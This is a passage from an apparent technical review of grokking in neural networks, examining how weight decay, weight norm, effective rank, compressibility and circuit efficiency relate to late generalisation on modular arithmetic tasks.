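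The amount of training data mattered too. With at least 60% of the pairs and λ = 1, the network generalised immediately, with no separate late phase. With 10% or 20%, it did not generalise within 40,000 steps.

### Effective rank of the weights

The progress measures require knowledge of the algorithm, which researchers rarely have for other tasks. A more general approach is to measure how simple the weight matrices are. Effective rank does this by treating the singular values σᵢ of a matrix as shares of a total:

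pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

effective rank = e^H

H is the entropy of the shares. If five singular values are equal, the effective rank is 5, and if all but one are zero, it is 1. In the earlier worked example with λ = 0.3, the single matrix has an effective rank of about 4.4 and the product of two matrices about 3.4. Multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves its effective rank unchanged, so uniform shrinking alone can't lower it. For the effective rank to fall, the smaller singular values must decrease relative to the larger ones.

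Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tracked this quantity in one-layer transformers trained on modular addition. (They used H divided by the ordinary rank, to compare matrices of different sizes.) They compared four settings, with three runs of each:

| Share of pairs in training | Weight decay | Generalisation | Effective rank |
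|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | λ = 1 | Late and sudden | Falls as test loss drops |
| 30% | None | None within the run | Stays high |
| 70% | None | Gradual | Falls |
| 90% | None | Early | Low from early in training |

In the run with weight decay, the rank of all the weight matrices fell at the same time as test loss. Yunis and colleagues judged this timing from plotted curves and did not measure any lag between the two. The plots also average over runs that generalised at different times, so they can't show which fell first.

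The two runs on 30% of the pairs differed only in weight decay, and only the one with decay simplified and generalised. The run on 90% also reached low effective rank, but without decay. Many of its singular values were above 1, and its weight norm was much larger than in the run with decay. Its largest singular values dominated because they had grown, whereas in the run with decay they dominated because decay had pushed most of the others close to zero. A network can therefore reach low effective rank with large or small weights, and it does not need weight decay to do so when training data are plentiful.

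### Compressed size of the network

A network can be simple in ways that singular values do not capture. For instance, a matrix of 1s and −1s in a regular pattern might have high rank but a short description. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, therefore estimated the length of a network's shortest description, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute this length exactly, but the size of any compressed file of the network gives an upper bound.

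Compressing the weights directly reveals very little, because they contain random detail left over from the start of training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore first removed as much detail as they could without changing the training loss by more than a fixed tolerance. They discarded small singular values and rounded the remaining numbers to a grid. They then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and searched for the cut-off and grid spacing that gave the smallest file.

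Storing a 128-by-512 matrix takes 65,536 numbers, while storing a rank-ten approximation takes only about 6,400. The complete procedure produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than direct compression did.

DeMoss and colleagues measured the compressed size of transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In the regularised networks, compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as test accuracy rose. The unregularised networks never generalised, and their compressed size generally stayed high. Effective rank also fell as networks generalised in the experiments of Yunis and colleagues. DeMoss and colleagues did not test their measure beyond modular arithmetic.

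These results are weak evidence about weight decay. The main regularised runs combined weight decay with random noise on the weights and a direct penalty on the logarithm of effective rank. Lower effective rank makes a network easier to compress, so the penalty may explain some of the fall in compressed size. Networks with weight decay alone also generalised late but ended up less compressible. When DeMoss and colleagues estimated the size of these networks by rounding alone, without the low-rank step, the rise and fall was not clear for addition and subtraction.

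Weight decay might not shorten the network's description much. A positive weight no larger than r, stored to a precision of δ, can hold log₂(r/δ) bits. Weight decay reduces r, but halving r saves only one bit per weight. Noise raises δ instead, which removes fine detail. This argument treats the weights separately and ignores the preference for low rank that arises when layers multiply, so it underestimates what weight decay can do in a deep network.

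The compressed size also enters a theoretical bound on generalisation. With high probability, for n training examples and a network with a description length of K,

test error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + constant) / 2n)

However, the bound is too loose to explain these results. With about 2,550 training examples, as in the addition task, it guarantees nothing unless the whole network can be compressed to less than about a kilobyte, and none of the networks could be.

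### Spectral entropy of the activations

Low-rank weights do not guarantee a simple representation, or the reverse, because the activations also depend on the inputs and the nonlinear operations. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured the activations directly. They recorded the d activations just before the output layer for 512 examples and computed their covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues give the amount of variation along each principal direction. With pᵢ as each eigenvalue's share of the total, the normalised spectral entropy is

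H̃ = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / ln d

It equals 1 when the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary along only one.

The main experiment trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, with λ = 1 and ten random starts. Spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.609 by the time test accuracy reached 99%, which took 14,360 steps on average. With d = 128, that is roughly a fall from 44 equally used directions to 19.

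Spectral entropy started to fall soon after memorisation, while test accuracy was still close to chance. In five further runs, Truong and colleagues measured how closely the ten main directions of activation matched sine and cosine functions of the correct answer. The match improved steadily throughout the plateau as entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.82 between the two. These results support the finding of Nanda and colleagues that the general algorithm develops gradually before test accuracy jumps.

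The more specific claims about timing are less convincing. Truong and colleagues report that entropy fell sharply before generalisation in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. But they date generalisation to when test accuracy reaches 99%, at the end of its rise, so entropy may have fallen sharply just as test accuracy began to rise. In a second task, composing permutations of five objects, entropy fell sharply before generalisation in only five of ten runs by their criterion.

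They also describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that entropy crosses before every generalisation. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some runs must have generalised before their entropy crossed it.

Truong and colleagues tested whether the fall in entropy matters by interfering with it. At each step, they mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's activations and included the mixed versions in the loss. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. In a control, they kept the mixing but rescaled the weights so that their norm followed that of the undisturbed runs. Generalisation then came about 8,300 steps later than in the undisturbed runs, and two of 30 runs did not generalise within 50,000 steps.

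The control shows that a change in the total weight norm can't explain the delay. But it doesn't establish that entropy is the cause, because mixing activations also changes the gradients, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. No run used rescaling without mixing, so the rescaling itself may have caused the extra delay. All ten runs in the original mixing experiment still generalised, so if mixing kept their entropy above the threshold, as the paper reports, crossing the threshold is not necessary for generalisation.

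Low entropy isn't enough for generalisation either. Truong and colleagues trained a network without attention on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Its activations had become simpler, but they showed almost no match with the sine and cosine waves of the Fourier algorithm. They suggest that such networks lack a helpful bias that attention provides. But the lack of attention can't be a general barrier, since the two-layer networks of Musat and of Lyu and colleagues learned modular addition without it.

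All of these experiments used group operations. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) similarly found that, across several architectures and optimiser settings, generalisation on modular addition follows how compressible the features are.

### Is weight decay what simplifies the network?

A late fall in rank or entropy shows that a network has become simpler by that measure. Showing that weight decay caused the change also requires comparing runs with different amounts of decay. Truong and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout their main experiments, so their results show a late simplification but don't identify its cause. In their undisturbed runs, the weight norm rose and then levelled off while entropy kept falling. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation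 and cleanup.

The broadest comparison comes from Yunis and colleagues, who varied λ in four larger systems:

- an image classifier;
- an image generator trained on handwritten digits;
- a speech recogniser;
- a 12-layer language model with the dimensions of a standard 160-million-parameter design.

At ordinary settings, the effective rank of nearly all weight matrices fell gradually during training, without any sudden generalisation. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank further in all four systems, and too much shrank all the weights to almost zero.

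Yunis and colleagues also deleted the smaller half of the singular values in every weight matrix except the last layer's. The networks still performed nearly as well, and the drop in performance shrank as λ rose. Weight decay had therefore concentrated the computation in fewer directions, rather than just changing a statistic of the weights.

The mechanism in these systems may differ from the one in linear networks. The linear theory predicts that weight decay balances neighbouring layers, so that each layer's output directions line up with the next layer's input directions. Yunis and colleagues found only weak alignment in most of the larger networks. Alignment was visible between the language model's key and query matrices, as the theorem for products of two matrices predicts. Very strong decay also aligned other layers of the language model, but the effect was much weaker in the other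 systems.

The data can lower the rank even without weight decay. In another experiment, Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer network without decay on photographs with either true or random labels. It fitted both sets perfectly, but its middle layers had a much lower effective rank with the true labels. Random labels have no shared structure, so the network had to memorise each one separately.

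This complicates the evidence from modular addition, where weight decay could lower the rank in two ways. It may suppress small singular values directly, as it seems to do in the larger systems. Or it may lead the network to the Fourier algorithm for some other reason, and the rank then falls because that algorithm needs few directions. Yunis and colleagues point out that low-rank weights follow from the Fourier solution. Nanda and colleagues propose that weight decay favours the general algorithm because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does to reach the same training loss.

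## Why would a general solution need smaller weights than a memorised one?

A network that memorises has to store something new for every training example, whereas a network that has learned the general rule already gets new examples right. Memorising should therefore take larger weights as the dataset grows, while the general rule should keep working with weights of the same size. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory of late generalisation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* and tested it, mainly on modular addition.

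### Output strength per unit of weight norm

A circuit is an internal mechanism that turns an input into a score for each possible answer. The theory assumes that a network can contain a memorising circuit, which is right only on the training examples, and a general circuit, which is right on all examples. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the scores it produces for a given weight norm.

As Lyu and colleagues point out, a ReLU network with L layers and no biases can compute any of its classifiers at any norm, because multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies every score by c^L and leaves the predicted class unchanged. The norm alone would therefore not be a useful measure. But the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the scores up even after the network classifies every training example correctly, while weight decay pulls the weights down.

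Varma and colleagues modelled how this balance divides the work. Let the two circuits have strengths w_G (general) and w_M (memorising), and let P_G and P_M be their weight norms at strength 1. If both give the same scores on the training data, the loss depends only on w_G + w_M. Weight decay then determines the split by minimising

P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ), with w_G + w_M fixed

In a plain ReLU network, κ is the number of layers. If κ is below 2, both circuits keep some strength, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). A general circuit that needs half the norm of the memorising one is four times as strong at κ = 1 and eight times as strong at κ = 1.2. If κ is 2 or more, only the more efficient circuit keeps any strength. The case κ = 2 matches the earlier result for a product of two weights, where the penalty is proportional to the size of the product.

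Efficiency alone does not produce a delay. Varma and colleagues simulated the model using two lookup tables as the circuits. When the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, it began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one. When both circuits learned equally fast, the test loss fell with the training loss. When the general circuit needed twice the norm of the memorising one, it never grew. The theory does not explain why general circuits develop more slowly in real networks.

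### The critical dataset size

A network needs some minimum weight norm to fit a dataset with a given score gap between right and wrong answers. Adding an example can't lower this minimum, because any weights that fit the larger dataset also fit the smaller one. The minimum also can't exceed the norm of the general solution at that gap, because the general solution fits every example. The minimum therefore rises with the number of examples until it reaches that limit.

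Varma and colleagues argue informally that fitting a new example requires extra weight norm only if the network does not already predict it correctly. For a handful of examples, memorising should need less norm than the general rule. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the general circuit well above this size and the memorising circuit well below it. If a task has few possible inputs, even the full set of them may be smaller than the critical size.

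The critical dataset size should not depend on λ, because λ multiplies the weight penalty on both circuits. It should affect only how long the change takes. The amount of data affects which solution has the smaller norm, which helps to explain why the delay depends so heavily on it. But Varma and colleagues could not explain why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. More data may not always help. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity (whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even) in which networks generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn from a larger one in the time allowed.

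### Retraining on less data

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, the task Nanda and colleagues had used. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on large parts of the true addition table, keeping those whose scores came almost entirely from the Fourier algorithm. They then compared the weight norm each kind needed to reach a given score. The memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples, while the general networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. Individual runs varied widely, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than general ones for the same score.

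A more surprising prediction is that a network should stop generalising if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They trained networks on the full table, then continued training them on only a subset. The general solution already fits every example in the subset, so the network doesn't need to change to fit the data. But below the critical size, memorising the subset requires a smaller weight norm than the general solution does.

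Test accuracy fell to almost zero on small subsets, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The fall was sharp as subset size decreased, and the curves for different values of λ almost coincided. Nine other tasks gave similar results, though the transition was independent of λ in most, not all, of them. These results are good evidence for the theory, because Varma and colleagues predicted both the collapse and its independence from λ. They also count against the idea that longer training always leads towards the general solution.

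Near the critical dataset size, the memorising and general circuits might both contribute to the output, so that a network generalises late but only partly ("semi-grokking"). Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, including one at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at intermediate accuracy and then generalised fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more, then jumped to 100% as its weight norm fell suddenly. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

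These runs support the theory less strongly, because the theory allows partial generalisation but does not require it. In the formula above, a mixture of circuits can last only if κ is below 2 or the circuits are exactly equally efficient, and κ is at least 2 in a plain network with two or more layers. Varma and colleagues also expect that many of the partly general networks would have generalised fully with more training.

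In practice, the critical size depends on the weights from which training starts. Networks retrained from the general solution reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, but a network trained from random weights needed about 2,000. A theory that compares only the best solutions can't explain this difference. In a separate check, networks that started from the general solution always reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so the randomly initialised networks had not found the best minimum. Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

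Other researchers use the term for the smallest dataset that works within a fixed training time. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put it at about 25% of the table. Their networks did not generalise within 30,000 steps when trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 107. They did generalise when trained to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" network that had already learned addition modulo 113. This happened even without weight decay and while the weight norm was rising, so neither weight decay nor a falling norm is always necessary for generalisation.

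However, the experiment does not refute Varma and colleagues. A teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct answers alone, which changes the training task. The 20% of the table is also more than the 12 to 16% on which some of their networks generalised after millions of steps. With ordinary labels, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found a lower weight norm at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 sampled runs that had a substantial delay between the two.

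### Why the efficient solution uses Fourier features

For modular addition, mathematicians can work out the most efficient solution without identifying any circuits. This solution has the largest margin for a given weight norm, where the margin is the smallest gap, over the training examples, between the score of the correct answer and the highest wrong score. Equivalently, it has the smallest norm for a given margin. As the penalty on the weights goes to zero, the global minimum of the penalised cross-entropy loss approaches this maximum-margin solution.

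Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, found that solution for a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For inputs a and b, the score of answer c is the sum over all neurons of

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

Each neuron has one list of weights for the first number (u), one for the second (v) and one for the answers (w). Morwani and colleagues proved that in every maximum-margin network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is the modulus, each neuron's three lists are cosine waves of the same frequency. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

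Each neuron uses a single frequency because mixing frequencies would add less to the average margin for the same weight norm. If the phases are aligned, a neuron's contribution to the average margin is proportional to the product of its three wave amplitudes at each frequency, summed over frequencies. Its squared norm is the sum of the squared amplitudes. If a neuron with a squared norm of 1 uses one frequency, each amplitude is 1/√3 and the product is 0.19. If it splits the squared norm equally between two frequencies, each amplitude is 1/√6 and the two products add up to only 0.14.

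The theorem also puts a number on the cost of the general rule. The largest margin at norm 1 is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

and it grows with the cube of the norm. For p = 113, a margin of 1 on the whole table requires a norm of about 16. The same network has at least this margin on any part of the table, so no training subset can require a larger norm. For large p, this ceiling grows roughly as √p.

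This theorem makes the strong assumption that the training set is the full table, so there are no unseen pairs, and it does not compare the general rule with memorising. It shows that Fourier features are the most efficient way to get the whole table right, although other solutions exist. It also uses an unusual norm, which sums the cubes of the neurons' norms instead of their squares.

Experiments suggest that the conclusion holds approximately beyond these assumptions. When Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with the ordinary squared penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in a neuron's input weights, compared with almost 100% in the squaring network with the special norm. However, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of its 56 possible frequencies, whereas the theorem predicts that a maximum-margin network uses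 all of them.

### How much data each solution needs

Weight decay can lead to the general rule only if the training set contains enough examples to identify it. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares how many examples networks need to learn modular addition in lazy training, where they behave like kernel methods, and in rich training.

Mohamadi and colleagues used a symmetry to prove a lower bound on how much training data kernel methods need. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols and starts from random weights, so shuffling the symbols makes the task neither easier nor harder. A kernel method with this symmetry must do equally well, on average, on every shuffled version of the addition table. But its predictions combine a limited set of functions, one group per training example, so a small training set gives too few functions to approximate all those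 tables. The method therefore needs at least a constant fraction of all p² pairs. With fewer, its expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

Networks with bounded weights need far less data when p is large. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms, about p^(5/3) examples are enough for the same kind of squaring network if its width is proportional to p and it fits the examples with close to the maximum margin. That is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table, or about 21% for p = 113 and 10% for p = 1,009. The constants could change these percentages considerably, so they show only how the requirement scales. In a regression version, where the network receives a, b and c and indicates whether a + b = c, about p² of the p³ possible examples are enough.

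Mohamadi and colleagues measure the size of a network by its largest absolute weight rather than by the sum of its squared weights. They chose this norm because earlier work linked it to Adam and AdamW. They also assume that training finds a solution with a nearly optimal norm or margin. In their regression experiments with a small explicit penalty, the largest weight after generalisation did not grow with p, which supports the assumption. The kernel bound is also limited because it concerns squared error, and a method with a large squared error might still give the correct answer the highest score. It is an open question whether kernel methods also need a constant fraction of the table to achieve high accuracy.

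The two bounds agree with Lyu and colleagues' earlier result that training starts near a kernel solution and later moves to one with small weights. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a wide enough squaring network can fit its training data in the kernel regime. In their experiments, the kernel hardly changed before the network fitted the data and changed a great deal afterwards. Starting from much smaller weights removed the delay in generalisation but slowed training.

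### When the true rule is expensive

Smaller weights are not always more correct. Suppose the two-weight model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained only on x = (1, 0) with correct answer 1. Decay shrinks w₂ to zero whatever its true value. If the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and w₂ starts at its true value of 1, the model is right on every input once it fits w₁. As decay then shrinks w₂, the squared error on an input with x₂ = 1 rises from almost 0 to about 1, while the training error stays close to zero.

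If w₂ instead starts at a random value with mean zero and variance ν², decay reduces its expected contribution to the squared error from 1 + ν² to 1. The error of 1 remains because decay can't move w₂ to its correct value. A model with one shared weight, ŷ = w(x₁ + x₂), would learn the same rule from the same example, and a small decay would barely change w. Whether the general solution needs only small weights depends on how the architecture shares weights between seen and unseen cases.

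The same dependence appears in the diagonal networks of Lyu and colleagues, where weight decay acts like a penalty on the absolute values of the input coefficients (ℓ1). For a rule that uses k of d inputs, standard bounds require on the order of k² log d examples with the ℓ1 preference, but kd with a preference for a small sum of squares (ℓ2). With k = 3 and d = 100,000, that is roughly 100 examples compared with 300,000, ignoring constants. This explains why 256 examples were enough for the network to generalise late. In their "misgrokking" example, the same preference was harmful because the true rule did not have a large ℓ1 margin.

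### How sharply the norm matters

Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, made this dependence quantitative for linear regression. Their most extreme result concerns noiseless data with far more features than examples. With n examples and p features, the true coefficient vector has roughly n/(2 ln(p/n)) entries of 1 or −1, and the rest are zero. The penalty on a coefficient vector b is

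N(b) = the minimum of ‖u‖₁ + (C/κ) · max|vᵢ|, over all u + v = b

Here C depends only on n and p, and κ is an adjustable number unrelated to the κ in the theory of circuits. The penalty splits the coefficients into two parts, u and v. It penalises u by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and v only by its largest entry. Raising κ lowers the penalty for spreading the coefficients over all the features.

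As n and p grow, the training error goes to zero for every κ other than 1. If κ is below 1, the fitted coefficients approach the true ones and the test error also goes to zero. If κ is above 1, the coefficients spread out over all the features, and the test error is as large as for a model that always predicts zero. A small change in the penalty near κ = 1 can therefore switch the model between complete success and complete failure on test data, even though the training error goes to zero on both sides. The critical dataset size marks a similar switch in which solution needs smaller weights, but it depends on the amount of data instead of the penalty.

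Kur and colleagues also asked how much the test error improves as a nearly exact fit becomes exact. They divided the change in test error by the change in training error for penalties on the ℓr norm, which is the sum of absolute values for r = 1 and the ordinary length for r = 2. In their setting, the number of examples n and the number of features p grow in proportion, with n smaller than p.

| Penalty and target | Effect of making a near-exact fit exact |
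|---|---|
| r between 1 and 2, very sparse target, few examples per feature | Test error falls, and falls more for smaller r or a sparser target |
| r = 1, sparse target, no noise, just enough data for recovery | Improvement per unit of training error is unlimited |
| r = 1, noisy data | Test error rises |
| r = 2, no noise | Ratio is zero |
| r = 2, noisy data | Test error rises |
| r from 1 to just below 2, Gaussian target with no sparsity | Test error rises |

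Xu and colleagues prove that ridge regression can generalise late. The rows for r = 2 need not contradict this, because the proof describes the slow decay of random initial weights, whereas Kur and colleagues compare finished solutions at different penalty strengths.

Kur and colleagues trained two-layer diagonal networks on 2,000 examples with 10,000 features and slightly noisy labels. They used no explicit penalty, because the scale of the initial weights already determines which norm the final solution minimises. This norm is close to ℓ1 when the initial weights are small and close to ℓ2 when they are large. The late improvement in test error was larger for smaller initial weights and for sparser targets, as the theory predicts.

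Transformers trained on modular arithmetic with AdamW also showed larger late improvements at smaller output scales, which should favour richer training. This agrees with the theory only qualitatively, because the theory requires a sparse target and nobody has established in which representation modular arithmetic is sparse for these transformers. Fourier features are an obvious candidate, but the experiment did not vary how many frequencies the task needs.

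### Measuring two circuits in one network

A serious objection to Varma and colleagues' theory is that researchers can't measure its central quantities cleanly. Nobody knows the algorithm behind memorisation, so Varma and colleagues define the memorising circuit's output as whatever remains after subtracting the Fourier part. On training examples, both circuits should favour the correct answer, so the subtraction tends to credit some of the memorising circuit's output to the general one. In partly general networks, the measured memorising score for the correct training answer was sometimes strongly negative, which is implausible for a circuit that has memorised that answer.

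Efficiency is also hard to define. The ratio of score to norm changes as a circuit grows, so a circuit has no single efficiency. The formula for dividing strength between circuits also adds their penalties as if they used separate weights, but in a real network, two circuits can share a weight.

Training separate networks avoids the subtraction, but random answers may not represent the true table well. Since a + b = b + a, a network that memorises sums can store one answer for both orders, but with random answers it has to store two. The experiment may therefore overstate how large the weights must be to memorise real sums. It is less likely to be wrong about the trend, since even a network that uses this shortcut has more to store as the dataset grows.

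The retraining experiments avoid these problems because they rely only on test accuracy, dataset size and λ. The margin theorems avoid them because margin and norm are properties of the whole network. The argument that the smallest norm for fitting the data rises until it reaches the norm that the general rule needs also avoids them. But without separate circuits, that argument doesn't predict partial generalisation or describe how one solution replaces the other during training.

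## Does weight decay cause late generalisation, or only accompany it?

If a general solution needs smaller weights than a memorised one, the weight norm should fall when a network moves from memorising to generalising, whether or not the fall caused the change. Observing the norm during ordinary training therefore can't show whether weight decay causes late generalisation. Researchers have instead changed the initial weights, the decay strength or the norm itself, and recorded whether and when the network generalised.

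### Large initial weights and a fixed norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trained networks at a series of fixed weight norms, rescaling all the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. In the simplest case, a small network learned from 100 examples labelled by a teacher network of the same shape. The training loss was close to zero at or above the standard initial norm and higher at smaller norms, so its plot against the norm looks like an L. The test loss was lowest near the standard norm and rose on both sides, forming a U.

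A network that starts with a large norm can fit the data while still on the right-hand side of the U. Weight decay then has to reduce the norm from its initial value w₀ to the best value w_c, which takes a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/λ. Lyu and colleagues later proved a delay of the same form.

The experiments agreed with this account. Networks that started at twice the standard norm did not generalise without decay, generalised late with λ = 0.03, and generalised sooner with λ = 1. Those that started at half the standard norm generalised quickly at all three settings. Liu and colleagues also produced late generalisation where it does not normally occur, by enlarging the initial weights and using less data. With initial weights six times the usual size, a classifier of film reviews fitted 1,000 examples within about 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps.

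In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual initial value also removed the delay, so that training and test accuracy rose almost together.

These results show that the scale of the weights matters, but they do not isolate the effect of weight decay. Larger initial weights also make training lazier, which can delay generalisation by itself. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict a property of molecules, starting from weights three times the usual size, the test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 without weight decay. They attribute this to some implicit regularisation.

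Later work disputed the idea that general solutions lie at smaller norms. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, networks generalised without weight decay while the norm kept rising. The U-shaped curve does not rule out general solutions at larger norms, because it records only the solutions that training finds at each norm, and there may be others. A ReLU classifier without biases can make the same predictions at any norm, so its general solutions also exist at larger norms.

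### Changing the decay strength

Varying only λ is a more direct test. The earlier sweeps that found a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) measured when networks generalise, and mostly left out runs that never generalised.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often a language model with 11,856 parameters generalised when trained on 80 of the 100 sums modulo 10. A run counted as a success if its accuracy on the other sums reached 70% at any point.

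| λ | Successful runs | Mean best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

Ootani reports ten runs per setting, which can't produce a rate of 27%. The figure matches a separate set of 300 runs at λ = 0.01, of which 81 succeeded. The other settings have so few runs that chance could explain the difference between the first two rows, but not the rise to 90% or the collapse at λ = 1.0.

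So decay changed whether the model generalised. The sweep is weaker evidence about late generalisation, because test accuracy in these runs followed training accuracy closely, without a long interval of memorisation. Decay was also not necessary, since a fifth of the runs succeeded without it.

The same study gives a reason to distrust comparisons of single runs. Ootani repeated 300 runs with one processor thread instead of four, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. The outcome flipped in 49 runs, but the total number of successes hardly changed (74 against 81). Near the boundary between success and failure, a single pair of runs with and without decay could easily differ for reasons unrelated to decay.

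### Weights that the training data leave free

In theory, decay should matter most in directions where the weights can move without changing the training outputs. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured the weights in those directions separately. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of all training outputs with respect to the weights, and let P project onto the directions v that leave those outputs unchanged to first order (Jv = 0). The unconstrained norm is then

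q = ‖Pθ‖

If a learning rule follows the loss gradient, which has no component in these directions, plus some other signal b, then for small steps

P(dθ/dt) = −λPθ − Pb

With b = 0, only decay acts on the unconstrained weights, as in the slow phase described earlier. If the directions stay fixed, a constant nonzero b makes these weights settle at −Pb/λ instead of zero. A learning rule that consistently deviates from the gradient could therefore prevent generalisation even with weight decay.

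Sager and colleagues tested nine learning rules on addition modulo 31, running each three times with the same coupled weight decay of 0.001. Two of the rules add a random component at right angles to the gradient, one drawing a new component at every step and the other keeping the same one throughout. A third, feedback alignment, replaces the weights that carry error signals backwards with fixed random numbers.

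| Learning signal | q at epoch 300 | q at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | 14.3 | 5.9 | Generalises |
| Gradient plus a new random component each step | 15.4 | 5.3 | Generalises |
| Gradient plus a fixed random component | 48.9 | 51.8 | Memorises |
| Feedback alignment | 28.5 | 26.6 | Memorises |
| Sign of each gradient entry | 49.1 | 134.7 | Memorises |

In the most informative comparison, between the two random components, only the one with a fixed direction prevented generalisation. Both made the same angle with the gradient, so the fixed one was no noisier than the other. But random pushes in changing directions largely cancel, while a constant push accumulates and keeps weight decay from shrinking the unconstrained weights.

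At epoch 300, all 27 runs had fitted the training data perfectly and had a test accuracy of zero. The unconstrained norm was already about 22 or below in every run that would later generalise, and above 27 in all the others. The total norms of the two groups overlapped, with a maximum of 42.2 among the runs that later generalised and a minimum of 41.3 among the rest.

This separation could reflect differences between the rules, since every rule either succeeded in all its runs or failed in all of them. Sager and colleagues therefore also varied λ under ordinary backpropagation, with five runs per setting. Without decay, no run generalised within 15,000 epochs, whereas all five did at each of four λ values from 0.0001 to 0.003. At λ = 0.01, the network could not fit its training data.

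That sweep is strong evidence that decay caused the generalisation, but it also shows that q has no universal threshold. With λ = 0.0001, q was still 31.3 at epoch 300, higher than under feedback alignment, but all five runs generalised. By epoch 750, q had fallen to 22.9, while under feedback alignment it had barely changed, so a value of q measured early in training does not indicate how much further the weights will shrink.

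### Clamping the norm

Weight decay could act through the total weight norm or through something else it changes at the same time. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tried to separate these possibilities by controlling the norm directly. They first trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 59 without controlling the norm, using AdamW with λ = 1. The norm rose during memorisation, then fell, and the networks generalised when it reached about 55. This value changed by only 1 to 2% when the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the addition table.

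The weight norm seems to have to cross a threshold before a network generalises, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also interpreted its results this way. Across five networks of the same width, the norm at generalisation varied by about 15%. But in Truong and colleagues' free runs, it depended on the decay strength and was about 49 at λ = 3 and about 63 at λ = 0.3.

To test the threshold, they clamped the norm. From a fixed early step onwards, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after each update, which kept the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its reference value, 54.6. The median number of steps to generalise over 16 runs was:

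| Held norm, ρ | η = 0.001 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so the norm does not have to cross a threshold. (A few runs at ρ = 1.30 had not generalised when training stopped at 30,000 steps.) But the time grew approximately as

T ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

so holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the delay. An experimenter who stopped at 20,000 steps would have concluded that a norm 30% above the reference prevents generalisation.

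Four task sizes, with moduli from 41 to 71, shared the exponent of about 7.5. At the smallest size, modulo 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 did not generalise in the time allowed, perhaps because the weights were too small to form the solution. At ρ = 1.30 the delay grew more slowly than the formula predicts. A one-layer transformer without normalisation layers gave the same kind of curve but an exponent of about 15. (Normalisation layers largely break the link between norm and delay.)

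When Truong and colleagues rescaled the norm once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times its reference value, and then let training continue, the median delay changed by a factor of only 1.2, because the optimiser soon restored the norm. Small initial weights did not speed up generalisation in this setting either, for the same reason.

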